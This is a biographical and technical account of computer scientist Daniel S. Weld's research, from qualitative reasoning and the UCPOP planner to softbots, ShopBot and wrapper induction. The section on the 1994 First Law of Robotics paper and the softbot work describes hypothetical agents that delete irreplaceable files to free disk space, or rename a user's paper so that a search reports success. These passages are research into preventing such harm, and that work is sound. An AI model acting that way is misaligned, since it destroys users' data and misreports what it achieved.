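# Daniel S. Weld: career and research from the MIT AI Lab to the University of Washington and Ai2

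## Education and doctoral work on qualitative reasoning, 1982 to 1988

Daniel S. Weld is an American computer scientist who has worked on qualitative reasoning, automated planning, software agents, information extraction from the web and how people work with AI systems. He earned two bachelor's degrees at Yale in 1982, then a master's degree (1984) and a doctorate (1988) at MIT. He taught at the University of Washington in Seattle for nearly 34 years from 1988, and co-founded Netbot (1996), AdRelevance (1998) and Nimble Technology (1999) while there. He then led Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for scientific papers, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, or AI2 in older sources), a Seattle nonprofit. A March 2025 notice for the *Generative AI and the Future of Research Speaker Series* at the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences lists him as chief scientist and general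 manager of Semantic Scholar and professor emeritus at Washington.

Weld's Yale degrees were in computer science and biochemistry, according to the biography on AI2's *Daniel S. Weld* page, and his master's work at MIT used both fields. He worked on programs that simulate molecular genetics, where small chemical steps repeat many times. His technique, aggregation, let a program recognise a repeating cycle and treat it as a single continuous process. He published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1986.

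Tomás Lozano-Pérez supervised Weld's doctorate at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Johan de Kleer, a founder of qualitative reasoning, sat on the committee. In *Theories of Comparative Analysis*, Weld (1988) credited de Kleer's "blunt criticism" with teaching him what mattered in qualitative reasoning. He also thanked Kenneth Forbus for introducing him to the field and Benjamin Kuipers for supplying the simulator that much of the thesis relies on.

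### Physics without numbers

Qualitative reasoning means predicting how a physical system behaves from directions of change and orderings of quantities, without exact numbers. For water in a pipe, it may be enough to know whether the pressure is above or below the level at which the pipe bursts. Similarly, a person can predict that a block on a spring will bounce back and forth without knowing its mass.

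The wider aim was to write down the unspoken judgement of experts. Physics classes teach students to solve equations, but Weld held that experts often rely on qualitative grounds to choose which equations to solve. He pointed to SYN, an early program for analysing electronic circuits, which applied every algebraic relation it could and produced far messier intermediate expressions than a trained engineer would write. De Kleer's later programs did better because they used an engineer's rough expectations about how a circuit behaves. Researchers hoped that such knowledge would also support automated design, fault diagnosis and tutoring programs.

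Kuipers's simulator, QSIM, illustrates qualitative reasoning. In one example, a spring connects a block on a frictionless table to a wall. The model has six quantities: position $X$, velocity $V$, acceleration $A$, force $F$, mass $M$ and spring constant $K$. Velocity is the rate of change of position, acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, and two laws give the remaining relationships: $F = MA$ and $F = -KX$. QSIM records each quantity as a pair: its place among "landmark" values such as zero, and its direction of change (increasing, steady or decreasing).

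To simulate what happens when the block is pulled to a negative position and released, QSIM looks up the few values each quantity could take next. There are only a few because quantities change continuously, so none can pass from negative to positive without going through zero. The program then discards combinations that break the laws of the model, keeps the rest as new states, and repeats the process from each one. In this example, the block speeds up, passes its rest position, slows, stops and turns round. The output is a tree of states, and each path through the tree is one possible behaviour.

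QSIM's tree usually contains more than one possible behaviour. QSIM uses the signs of quantities but not their sizes, so for this model it produces oscillations that grow and others that shrink, as well as the steady oscillation of an ideal spring. Weld's methods start after a person has picked the intended behaviour from the tree.

### The question of the thesis

A simulation predicts how a system behaves. Comparative analysis, the subject of Weld's thesis, works out how that behaviour would differ if one parameter changed, and explains why. An example is working out how the period of an oscillating block, the time of one full swing, would change if the block were heavier.

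Any physics textbook gives the formula $T = 2\pi\sqrt{M/K}$, which shows that the period increases with mass, but neither of Weld's methods has this formula to work with. Engineers already had sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly one quantity depends on another, but it needs an explicit equation for the quantity of interest and doesn't explain the number it produces. Weld wanted programs to be able to explain such effects. A design program that widens a wire to speed up a circuit should be able to work out what else will change and why, so that it can counteract the bad effects. A tutoring program should be able to explain what a stronger compressor would do to a refrigerator.

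### Differential qualitative analysis

Differential qualitative (DQ) analysis carries a change through the system's equations one step at a time. It labels each quantity in the altered system as greater than before, the same, or less. Forbus had proposed the idea and the name in 1984 but had not built a program, and Weld found a serious flaw in Forbus's definition. It compared the two systems instant by instant over one stretch of time. This fails when the change makes the stretch longer or shorter, as extra mass does to a swing.

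The trouble shows up in a sentence that sounds harmless: "the force on the heavier block is the same." At a given moment it is generally false, because the heavier block lags behind and the spring is stretched by a different amount. At a given *position* it is true. Weld called position the "perspective" of the comparison, and making perspectives explicit is the main idea of this half of the thesis. In his notation, with a hat for the altered system, velocity is lower from the perspective of position when

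$$|\hat V(\hat X^{-1}(x))| < |V(X^{-1}(x))|$$

for every position $x$ that both blocks pass through. Here $X^{-1}(x)$ is the time at which the original block reaches $x$, so the formula compares the two speeds at the same place and usually at different times.

With that in hand, the argument for the heavier block goes as follows:

1. The spring is the same, so at each position the force is the same.
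2. The mass is greater, so at each position the acceleration is less.
3. Both blocks start from rest at the same place, so at each later position the heavier one is moving more slowly.
4. Both cover the same distance to the rest position, so the heavier one takes longer.

The last step is Weld's "duration rule", and its proof is short. The time needed to travel from the starting point $x_0$ to the rest position at zero is the sum of all the small distances, each divided by the speed there. A lower speed at every point therefore gives a larger total:

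$$\int_{x_0}^{0}\frac{dx}{\hat V(x)} > \int_{x_0}^{0}\frac{dx}{V(x)}$$

where $V(x)$ now means the speed at position $x$.

The perspective has to be chosen carefully. Weld imagined two identical fermentation tanks, each with a machine meant to log the alcohol level once an hour. One machine has a slow motor, so its readings come late and show a larger rise from one to the next. An inspector who sees only the logs would think that tank was fermenting faster. Weld proved that the same quantity can be higher from one perspective, lower from another and unchanged from a third. He also gave a counterexample showing that the inference in step 3 can fail if the perspective is anything other than position.

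The four steps also cover only the first quarter of the period, ending when the block reaches its rest position. Explaining the rest requires knowing that the heavier block swings out just as far on the other side, which Weld's program, CA, could not establish from the model's basic equations alone. His short version of the explanation states this as an assumption in parentheses ("assuming it travels the same distance"). When he added equations for the conservation of energy, CA could show that the maximum displacement stays the same and that all four quarters lengthen.

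### Exaggeration

Exaggeration gives the same answer by a different method. If the block were infinitely heavy, it would hardly move, so its period would be infinite. A smaller increase in mass should therefore lengthen the period too.

Weld split this into three phases. The "transform" phase sets the mass to infinity. The "simulate" phase derives the consequences. Because the force is finite, the acceleration is infinitesimal, and so is the speed, which means the block takes infinite time to cover a finite distance. The "scale" phase compares this infinite time with the finite time of the ordinary block, which shows that more mass makes the swing take longer. This argument has the same gap after the first quarter, and energy equations close it in the same way.

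Infinite and infinitesimal quantities are easy to reason about incorrectly, and Weld noted that earlier attempts to use them in AI programs had often been inconsistent. He used the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the real numbers that the logician Abraham Robinson had made rigorous in the early 1960s. In this system, every real number has a "halo" of other numbers infinitely close to it.

Most of the technical work went into simulating with such numbers. A quantity that leaves zero and grows at a normal rate stays in the halo of zero for only an infinitesimal time, yet it takes a finite time to reach any ordinary positive number. So the time a quantity spends in one state and the time it takes to arrive in the next can differ, even when no state lies between them. Weld's simulator had to track both times to avoid producing a huge number of impossible behaviours.

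Considering an extreme case often gives a simpler explanation. For example, hot oil flowing through a pipe loses heat to a coolant. If the oil moved infinitely fast, it would have no time to cool, so faster oil comes out hotter. The same argument works if the coolant warms up along the way or the pipe wall stores heat, because the details of the heat flow don't matter at infinite speed. DQ analysis has to work through those details, and it could determine how the exit temperature would change only for the simplest of the heat exchangers Weld discussed.

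### Correct answers, silence and mistakes

Weld proved the inference rules of DQ analysis sound, so an answer derived from them is correct for the model. The method always finishes but does not always return an answer, as Weld (1987) acknowledged in the laboratory memo that became a paper in *Artificial Intelligence* the following year. For example, DQ analysis can establish that a cannonball fired upwards at a higher speed reaches its peak later, but without energy equations it cannot establish that the ball climbs higher or takes longer to fall. Exaggeration gets all three results from the same simple model.

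Weld traced the difference to the form of the equations. The DQ rules match patterns in how a model is written, so an equivalent model in another form may fit none of them. Exaggeration only requires running the equations forward.

The proofs behind the guarantee also assume that the change preserves the order of events, so that the heavier block still passes its rest position, stops and returns. But a change can reorder events, as when oil that used to reach the coolant's temperature exactly at the end of the pipe now reaches it halfway along. Weld added search procedures for these cases and stated that his methods for finding the alternative behaviours are neither complete nor sound.

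Exaggeration can simply be wrong. It draws a straight line, in effect, from the present value to the extreme one and reads off the slope. That works if the system responds in one direction throughout. Weld's counterexample is

$$Y = X + \frac{1}{X}$$

for positive $X$. Send $X$ to infinity and $Y$ becomes infinite, which suggests that raising $X$ raises $Y$. Send $X$ towards zero and $Y$ becomes infinite again, which suggests the opposite. The true answer depends on where $X$ starts. Trying both extremes exposes this case, but a curve with more bends can pass the test and still mislead. Weld found no general qualitative way to rule such curves out.

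Taking a quantity to the wrong extreme can also produce a wrong answer. To work out how warmer feed water affects the steam from a boiler, Weld's program raised the water temperature to infinity, which could lead to the conclusion that the steam gets hotter. In the simple boiler Weld had in mind, the steam temperature does not change, and the program should have stopped at the boiling point. Zero is also risky, because many systems behave in a fundamentally different way there. A very weak spring still pulls a block back, for example, but a spring with no stiffness never does. The program therefore shrank quantities to infinitesimals rather than to zero.

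Neither method can answer some questions. If the block is pulled further out before it is released, its period stays the same because the extra speed exactly makes up for the extra distance. This holds only when the spring's force is strictly proportional to its stretch. Qualitative models record only that the force grows with the stretch, so they cannot distinguish an ideal spring from a pendulum, whose period does change with the size of the swing. The methods fail in a similar way when a cannonball is made heavier. Gravity pulls harder on it, but it is also harder to accelerate, and without numbers the methods cannot show that the two effects cancel.

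Weld tested the methods on more than fifty problems, up from the dozen examples in the 1987 memo. The computation required for DQ analysis grows polynomially with the length of the behaviour, while exaggeration can require searching a tree of possibilities that grows exponentially. He counted three problems on which the tree became truly unmanageable, although the appendix of test runs marks five. He advised using the methods together, starting with DQ analysis and trusting any answer it gives. If it gives none, he recommended exaggerating, checking the result against whatever DQ analysis did establish, and then exaggerating in the opposite direction to see whether the prediction reverses. He thought the answer would then probably be correct, except in some pathological cases.

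He was less positive about the field as a whole. Ambiguity seemed unavoidable in qualitative arithmetic, and the branching it caused limited all these techniques to models of about a dozen quantities. Returning to the theme of his work on aggregation, he suggested that programs would need several simplified models of the same system and a way to choose among them.

Other researchers soon took up the ideas. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote a program much like Weld's hyperreal simulator after learning of exaggeration, and Weld in turn used one of Davis's rules. Weld turned his dissertation into a book, *Theories of comparative analysis* (MIT Press, 1990). That year he and de Kleer also edited *Readings in Qualitative Reasoning about Physical Systems*, a collection of the field's main papers. Editing it with a former examiner two years after his doctorate suggests that Weld had become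 a recognised figure in the field. By 1992 he was publishing on planning.

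## Planning, software agents and the First Law of Robotics paper, 1988 to 1996

Weld won a Presidential Young Investigator award in 1989, a year after joining the University of Washington's computer science department, and an Office of Naval Research Young Investigator award in 1990. AI2's biography lists him as a founding editor of the *Journal of AI Research* and as program chair of AAAI-96, the main American AI conference. The author notes in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, July 1994) list him as associate editor of the journal.

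Oren Etzioni, Weld's co-author on that article, came to Washington from Carnegie Mellon in February 1991 and started a project on software agents that autumn. By 1992 he and Weld were publishing together on planning with incomplete information, and Weld joined the agent project after November of that year. Much later, Etzioni became the founding chief executive of Ai2, according to the University of Washington's *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus* page.

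### Planning with as few decisions as possible

A planner is a program that finds a set of actions, and an order for them, that leads from a described starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Planning is hard mainly because one action's effects can undo another action's preconditions.

A least-commitment planner delays each decision until it is necessary. For example, someone flying to a conference needs a ticket and a guidebook but has no reason yet to decide which to buy first. By 1992 most researchers preferred planners that left the order of actions open in this way. But those with mathematical guarantees could handle only very simple actions, and the AI researcher Drew McDermott had written that anyone wanting such a guarantee "had better build a linear planner", meaning one that always works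 with a fixed sequence.

In *UCPOP* (1992), Penberthy and Weld showed that this was too pessimistic. Their planner handles actions whose effects depend on circumstances and actions that affect every object of some kind. In their opening example, a briefcase, a paycheck and a dictionary are at home, with the paycheck in the briefcase. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home, but moving the briefcase also moves whatever is inside it.

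UCPOP begins with two dummy steps. The effects of "Start" describe the initial situation, and the preconditions of "Goal" are the things to achieve. It then fills in the plan between them:

1. To get the briefcase to the office, it adds a step that moves it there.
2. The same step can deliver the dictionary, provided the dictionary is inside. That becomes a new subgoal.
3. The paycheck is already at home, so "Start" satisfies that part of the goal.
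4. But moving the briefcase would carry the paycheck off. UCPOP therefore adds the subgoal that the paycheck is not in the briefcase, and a step that takes it out.
5. It adds a step that puts the dictionary in. Nothing remains to be done, so it stops.

The planner catches the problem in step 4 because it records why each step is there. The record is a causal link, written

$$S_i \xrightarrow{\;e,\,r\;} S_j$$

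which means that effect $e$ of step $S_i$ supplies the precondition $r$ of step $S_j$. Another step $S_k$ threatens the link if it could make $r$ false and the plan still allows it to fall between the two. UCPOP can order $S_k$ before $S_i$ or after $S_j$. Otherwise it can keep the harmful effect from occurring, either by restricting which objects the step applies to or by making the effect's condition false. In the example, reordering is impossible because nothing can come before "Start" or after "Goal". The effect, however, depends on the paycheck being in the briefcase, and the planner can change that.

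The finished plan leaves open whether the paycheck comes out before or after the dictionary goes in. Penberthy and Weld reported that UCPOP solved the problem in about half a second after considering 12 partial plans. They proved that any plan the method returns achieves the goal (soundness) and that a suitable search will find a plan if one exists (completeness). The search can take exponential time.

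### An agent that cannot know everything

Those proofs assume that the planner has a complete description of the starting state, that the set of objects is fixed and finite, and that only the planner's actions change anything. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the description counts as false.

The Washington group was meanwhile building a softbot, or software robot, which acts by issuing commands and reading the replies. It worked in UNIX, the operating system on the department's machines, and over the internet. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal pointed out in *Building Softbots for UNIX* (1994) that no agent in this environment could know the name of every file it could reach. An agent's information also went out of date as people logged in and out or renamed and deleted files.

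Etzioni and Weld gave the example of the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU". The softbot may have a record of one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon, but under the closed-world assumption it would infer that there are no others and could send confidential memos to the wrong person. Asking the user whenever a request gives only a surname would be a nuisance, so the softbot instead ran a command that lists every Mitchell at the university, and asked only if it found several. It also recorded that its list of Mitchells there was now complete.

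In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) built a planner called XII around "local closed-world" knowledge, which records that the planner's information about some part of the world is complete. For example, after running the UNIX command `ls -a`, which lists all the files in a directory, XII stores the names and a statement that there are no others. When a later step depends on whether a file is in that directory, XII first looks for the fact in its database. If the fact is absent, XII treats it as false if its knowledge of the directory is complete and as unknown otherwise.

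XII is based on UCPOP but can act before its plan is finished. To carry out "print all the files in this directory", UCPOP would need a list of the files at the outset. XII can plan and run the listing command, then plan to print each file listed. It also tracks when an action makes its information incomplete. For example, compressing a file makes its length unknown, so XII no longer has the lengths of all the files in that directory.

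In tests on 22 file-handling problems, 13 of them solvable, the softbot with this machinery examined 420 plans, executed 55 steps and used 109 seconds of processor time. Without it, the softbot examined 3,707 plans, executed 724 steps, used 966 seconds and ran out of time on eight problems. The gain was smaller on a second set of 14 solvable problems, where the softbot used 94 seconds with the machinery and 160 without it.

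A planner that acts before its plan is complete risks doing something it cannot undo. Golden and colleagues noted that a deletion made early in the search can make a solvable goal unsolvable, which makes it hard to define completeness for such a planner. Etzioni and colleagues noted that a planner asked to find a file called "core-dump" could rename someone's paper "core-dump" and report success. If the next step were to delete that file, the paper would be lost. Their language therefore had "find-out" goals, which rule out changing the thing the agent is asked to find out about. It also had "hands-off" conditions, which could, for example, forbid the agent to delete any files.

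### Making Asimov's rule precise

A sound planner guarantees that its plan achieves the goal, but the plan can still do damage. Many plans may achieve the same goal with different side effects, meaning changes that are not part of the goal. Weld and Etzioni addressed this problem at AAAI-94, held in Seattle in July 1994.

Science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. It takes priority over the law that robots must obey orders. In *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to define "harm" precisely enough for a program, and how an agent could avoid it with a feasible amount of computation. They also asked what the agent should do when avoiding harm conflicts with an order, and when it should stop people from harming themselves.

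"The First Law of Robotics" describes two scenarios. A construction robot told to fill a pothole fills it, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that had no backup.

One way to rule out such behaviour is to give the agent a utility function, which ranks possible states of the world. Weld and Etzioni thought this would take too much computation, since the agent would have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one and might have to examine every plan. Formally proving that each action is harmless was also intractable. A third option was to engineer simple reactive agents carefully, but someone would have to redo the work for each goal and for each user with a different idea of harm. They chose instead to add two restricted kinds of constraint to an ordinary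 planner.

### "Dont-disturb": changes the agent must never make

The stronger constraint, `dont-disturb`, names a condition that the agent must not break at any point in its plan. In the disk example it reads

$$\text{dont-disturb}(\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file}))$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $f$ stands for any file. Each file must either have a copy on tape or still exist.

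Formally, let $W_0$ be the description of the world at the start and $W_j$ the description after the $j$-th action. A sequence of actions satisfies $\text{dont-disturb}(C)$ if, at every step $j$ and for every way $\theta$ of filling in the variables,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the condition follows from the description. Anything that satisfied the condition when the agent received its command must keep satisfying it throughout.

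Such a constraint differs from an ordinary goal, which the agent has to make true. If the condition is that all of a user's files are private, and one is already public, the agent may leave it public but must not expose any others. These constraints also cannot contradict one another, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. No general procedure can decide whether a set of ordinary requirements on behaviour is consistent.

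Weld and Etzioni also said that $\text{dont-disturb}(P \land \neg P)$ is a legal way to tell the agent to leave $P$ as it is. The formal definition does not quite support this, because $P$ is never both true and false at the start, so the constraint as written forbids nothing. It has the intended meaning only if $P$ and $\neg P$ count as separate constraints.

When a `dont-disturb` constraint conflicts with an order, the constraint takes precedence. For example, the agent should refuse to free disk space if the only way to do so is to delete valuable files.

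### How the planner finds and repairs a violation

The method extends how UCPOP handles threats. Before adding an action, the planner compares each of its effects with each constraint. The result is "true" if the effect always breaks the constraint, "false" if it never can, and otherwise the conditions under which it would. For example, if the constraint is "$P$ or $Q$" and the action makes $P$ false, the result is "not $Q$", because the action breaks the constraint only if $Q$ is also false.

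Unless the answer is "false", the planner has to make one of four repairs:

- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the planner can add the action. Deleting a temporary file that the agent itself created would qualify, since the file did not exist when the agent received its command.
- **Confront.** If the effect happens only under some condition, the planner adds a subgoal that makes the condition false. UCPOP did the same when it took the paycheck out of the briefcase.
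- **Evade.** The planner arranges for the dangerous circumstances not to hold after the action. In the example just given, it makes sure that $Q$ is true.
- **Refuse.** The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the softbot with an almost full disk considers the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a document. The planner compares the command's effect, that `paper.tex` is no longer a file, with the backup constraint and finds that the command would violate the constraint if `paper.tex` is not on tape. Disavowal fails because the file existed at the start, and confrontation fails because the command deletes the file unconditionally. The planner can evade the harm by copying the file to tape first. If it cannot, it must reject the deletion and find another way to free space.

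Each comparison takes little computation, at most proportional to the number of basic facts in the action's effects multiplied by the number in the constraint. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions may speed up planning by leaving fewer options to explore, but it may also force a much longer search for a safe plan, or one that never ends. When the planner has not yet chosen which object an action applies to, the comparison may be too cautious, so the planner can miss a safe plan, but it will not accept an unsafe one.

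### "Restore": leaving things as they were

Some changes are acceptable as long as the agent undoes them. A softbot may have to uncompress old mail files to search them, and the user only wants them compressed again afterwards. For such cases Weld and Etzioni defined `restore`, which applies only after the last action. With $W_n$ as the final state and $G$ as the user's goal, the rule is

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } (W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta)$$

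Under the second alternative, the goal overrides tidiness, so if a user asks the agent to leave a file uncompressed, it does. As with `dont-disturb`, tidiness is measured against the starting state, so the agent need not clean up after anyone else.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness, and then adds a clean-up goal for each mess the plan would leave. Cleaning can make a new mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner checks the clean-up actions too. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next.

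This method does not always produce a tidy plan even when one exists. The first phase may choose an action that leaves a permanent mess when another action would achieve the same goal without one. Reconsidering every such choice could mean searching through all possible plans. Weld and Etzioni had not run into this problem in the cases they tried, which they attributed to most actions in software and in kitchens being easy to reverse.

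### Limits of the guarantee

A plan that passes the checks is guaranteed not to break a `dont-disturb` constraint, whichever permitted order the agent carries out its steps in. This guarantee depends on much the same assumptions as UCPOP. The agent must have complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing else may change the world, and every action must have fully predictable effects. Each action's description must also list every change the action makes.

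An agent on a real network could not meet these conditions. XII, presented at the same conference, was built because the softbot lacked complete information. Other people also used the same machines. Etzioni and Weld acknowledged in their softbot article that the safety ideas were "preliminary and as yet unimplemented". The paper therefore contains no test of whether the method would prevent harm in practice.

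The method also relies on people to recognise most harms. Someone has to write the constraints, and Weld and Etzioni gave examples (never delete certain documents, never handle a gun) but no procedure for compiling a full list. They asked whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm. The agent cannot foresee a harm that is missing from its action descriptions. For instance, the backup constraint would let it delete a file that another program needs, as long as there was a copy on tape.

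Weld and Etzioni also sketched two other properties. A "thrifty" agent would use as few valuable resources as possible, but finding the thriftiest plan might mean examining every plan. A "vigilant" agent would stop people from harming themselves, to cover the second half of Asimov's law, on harm through inaction. Programs that ask "Do you really want to delete all your files?" already do this in a primitive way. A more advanced agent could have constraints that name the people they apply to, so that it would try to stop one user, or everyone, from breaking them.

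Weld and Etzioni saw serious problems with vigilance. The agent would not know what other people were trying to do, so it might tidy away something they still needed. Weld and Etzioni expected users to find this "extremely annoying". An agent with incomplete knowledge of its world might also spend all its time looking for dangers and never do useful work.

They presented the scheme to show what technical problems Asimov's law raises and how one might begin to solve them, not as the right way to design agents. They credited earlier researchers with versions of both constraints, and claimed as their own the precise definitions, the way of fitting them into standard planners and the analysis of how much computation the constraints require. Their main argument was that society would not accept autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe. The most important open question, in their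 view, was how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

The paper drew at least one direct reply. David Pynadath and Milind Tambe presented *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* at a workshop on agents in Seattle in August 2001 and published it that year. In *OLD technical publications by Daniel S. Weld*, a list of his papers up to 2011, Weld put the First Law paper under intelligent user interfaces rather than automated planning. Decades later he took a different approach to the relationship between people and AI, arguing for systems that people can understand.

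By the mid-1990s software agents were so fashionable that the word "agent" had lost its precision. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) surveyed the many things researchers meant by it, including a "backseat driver" that keeps making suggestions. The following year Weld co-founded Netbot, which turned agent research into a shopping search service.

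## Companies and information extraction from the web, 1996 to 2012

Weld and Etzioni formed Netbot in Seattle in May 1996. Its first product, Jango, was a shopping program that worked alongside a web browser. A shopper typed a product, or just a clue such as a book's author, and Jango searched the relevant shops and review sites all at once. It then listed prices, specifications and reviews, and could fill in the order form for whatever the shopper chose. Baker (1997), in *Netbot shops the Internet's myriad malls*, reported that four venture-capital firms had invested more than $1 million. The university licensed some of the technology to Netbot and held shares in the company. Netbot hoped to earn money by selling sponsorships of product categories to manufacturers and advertising to retailers.

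Jango drew on the softbot research and on MetaCrawler, which Etzioni and the graduate student Erik Selberg had built to query six search engines at once and merge the results. According to the University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on line shopping* (1997), the test version covered books, cigars, computer products, films, music and wine, and Netbot planned to add categories every week.

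A shopping agent needs the location of each shop's search box and the layout of its results pages. Most agents at the time relied on hand-written code for each site. Weld's group wanted an agent that could determine both for an unfamiliar site without such code.

### An agent that learns to shop

*A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, 1997) presented ShopBot, which needed only the address of a shop's home page and a general description of the type of product. The description listed the product's attributes, some popular examples and the words shops use to label their search boxes.

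ShopBot didn't understand the language on the pages. It took advantage of the way shops design their sites for human customers. They make products easy to find, describe everything they stock in a consistent format, and start each product on a new line. Before anyone went shopping, the program studied each shop as follows:

1. It followed links from the home page and collected the forms it found, discarding those that asked for things like a name and a phone number.
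2. It decided what to type into each box by comparing the text in front of the box with its list of labels.
3. It searched for made-up products to learn what the shop's "not found" page looked like.
4. It searched for several popular products. If most of these searches failed, it gave up on the form. Otherwise it removed the material that appeared at the top and bottom of every successful page.
5. It split the rest into lines and reduced each line to a pattern of formatting tags and text. For example, `<li>Quicken <b>$42.95</b>` would become `<li>text<b>text</b>`, and so would a line for any other product in the same format.
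6. It gave each pattern a score and took the highest-scoring one as the shop's format for products.

The score was a simple sum:

$$\text{score} = n_{\text{text}} + n_{\text{price}} + n_{\text{attribute}}$$

The three terms count the lines with that pattern that contained any text, those that contained a price, and those that contained at least one of the required product attributes. This worked because shops usually stock several versions of a popular product, so product lines tend to outnumber other kinds. ShopBot repeated the process for each form and kept the form with the best score. Learning a shop took 5 to 15 minutes.

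ShopBot could then compare prices quickly by filling in all the shops' search forms in parallel, picking out the lines that matched each shop's pattern, and sorting the results by price. It still used hand-written code to read the prices.

Doorenbos and colleagues tested ShopBot with seven people who had used the Netscape browser but were new to online shopping. They asked each person to find the best price for four software products using ShopBot, Netscape's search tools, or those tools and a list of twelve shops that ShopBot covered. The table gives the average time and prices for each group.

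| Group | Time | Navigator | eXceed | Word | Quicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopBot (3 people) | 13 min 20 s | $30.71 | $373.06 | $282.71 | $42.95 |
| Search tools and shop list (2 people) | 112 min 30 s | $38.21 | not found | $282.71 | $41.50 |
| Search tools only (2 people) | 58 min 30 s | $40.95 | $610.00 | $294.97 | $42.95 |

The people with the list of shops took longest, apparently because they worked through the shops one by one. Doorenbos and colleagues suspected that the tedium also led to mistakes. One person in that group found no price for eXceed, and the other found a price for the wrong version. But one of them found a lower price for Quicken than ShopBot did, at a shop ShopBot didn't cover. The groups were too small for a reliable comparison of prices, though the difference in time was large.

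In another test, someone unfamiliar with ShopBot found ten software shops with search pages, and the program could shop at all of them. The result is less impressive because the researchers had studied four of the ten while designing ShopBot. They also had to give it the address of one shop's search page, because the only link to it was a clickable image.

The approach did carry over to another type of product, music CDs. After a day's work describing CDs, the researchers had ShopBot working at four CD shops. BargainFinder, an earlier agent that its developer had tailored to each shop by hand, worked at three. Three other shops had blocked BargainFinder, and better learning could not solve that problem.

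ShopBot could not use shops that had no search form or that put their product information in images. It also confused upgrades with full products and listed the upgrades higher because they cost less.

The *NETbot* page of CoMotion, the university's office for commercialising research, describes Netbot as the first commercial price comparison service on the internet. On 30 October 1997, the web portal Excite agreed to buy the company. Excite's *Agreement and Plan of Reorganization* (1997) set the price at $35 million, payable in Excite shares. The following year, Excite used Jango's technology to add company information, news and sports scores to its search results, according to InternetNews' *Excite to Mix Content With Results*. Excite merged with @Home Network in 1999, and the combined company went bankrupt in 2001.

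### Wrapper induction

ShopBot's method depended on conventions common to online shops, but other sites also held structured information, such as telephone directories and lists of email addresses. To use one of these sites, a program needed a wrapper, a small procedure that extracts records from that site's pages. Programmers usually wrote wrappers by hand, which was slow and error-prone. In *Wrapper Induction for Information Extraction*, Kushmerick, Weld and Doorenbos (1997) showed how a program could learn a wrapper from example pages on which the records were already labelled. Doorenbos was by then working at Netbot.

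Their example was a page listing countries and their telephone codes. In the page's HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display it, one row reads `<B>Congo</B> <I>242</I><BR>`. The tags put the country in bold and the number in italics. The rows for Egypt, Belize and Spain have the same form. The labels tell the program which pieces of text are countries and which are codes, and it looks for strings that reliably surround them:

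1. The text after every country starts with `</B>`, so this string can mark the end of a country. In the same way, `</I>` can mark the end of a code.
2. The text before every code ends with `<I>`, so this can mark the start of a code.
3. The text before every country ends with `<B>`, but the page's heading and the word "End" at the bottom are also in bold. The program therefore needs two more strings, one to show where the heading ends and one to show where the footer begins. Here `<P>` and `<HR>` work.

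The wrapper consists of these six strings. To read another page from the same site, the program skips past the first `<P>`. Then, while another `<B>` comes before the next `<HR>`, it copies the text between `<B>` and `</B>` as a country and the text between the next `<I>` and `</I>` as its code. A wrapper for records with $K$ fields needs $2K+2$ strings. These can be any text, not only HTML tags.

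A small change in the page can break this wrapper. If the site stopped using italics for the codes, the wrapper would look for an `<I>` that was no longer there. Other changes can make it return wrong answers. If the site added a second `<P>` above the heading, the wrapper would start too early, copy the heading as the first country and pair it with Congo's code. Congo would be missing from the list, but the remaining rows would still be correct, so the mistake could be hard to notice. ShopBot also had to learn a shop again if the shop's search form or results page changed.

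Kushmerick and colleagues also worked out how many labelled pages the program needs. Let $\epsilon$ be the highest acceptable error rate and $\delta$ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. If the program has seen $n$ pages containing $T$ records in total, the risk is below $\delta$ when

$$\left[1-2\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^{T}\right]^{2K}\left[1-2\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^{n}\right]^{2} > 1-\delta$$

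For records with four fields, five records to a page and both limits set at 0.1, this requires 72 pages. The second factor accounts for almost all of them, because each page supplies several records to learn from but only one heading and one footer.

In practice the program needed far fewer pages than the formula's figure of about 105. It learned a wrapper that made no mistakes on test pages after an average of about 5 pages for OKRA, an email directory, and about 29 for BigBook, a telephone directory. Kushmerick and colleagues concluded that their bound was too loose by roughly a factor of ten.

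Labelling pages by hand would have defeated much of the purpose, so they also showed how to combine simple "recognisers", each of which looks for one kind of field. A recogniser might miss some real examples, as a list of large companies would miss small ones, or accept false ones, as a recogniser for country codes would if it accepted any number. Because fields never overlap, the program could reject any doubtful match that overlapped a certain one. This required at least one recogniser that made no mistakes, and became impractical if any recogniser made both kinds of error.

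The researchers examined 100 randomly chosen sites from an independent index and found that wrappers of this type could handle 48 of them. The wrappers could not handle the other 52, even with perfect labels.

### AdRelevance, Nimble and Madrona

Weld's second company, AdRelevance, started in 1998 and also collected structured information from other people's websites. Its software searched commercial sites for banners, sponsorships and other advertising and stored the details in a database. Advertisers could use it to see where competitors were advertising and to check that their own campaigns were running, according to InternetNews' *AdRelevance Signs Beta Customers*.

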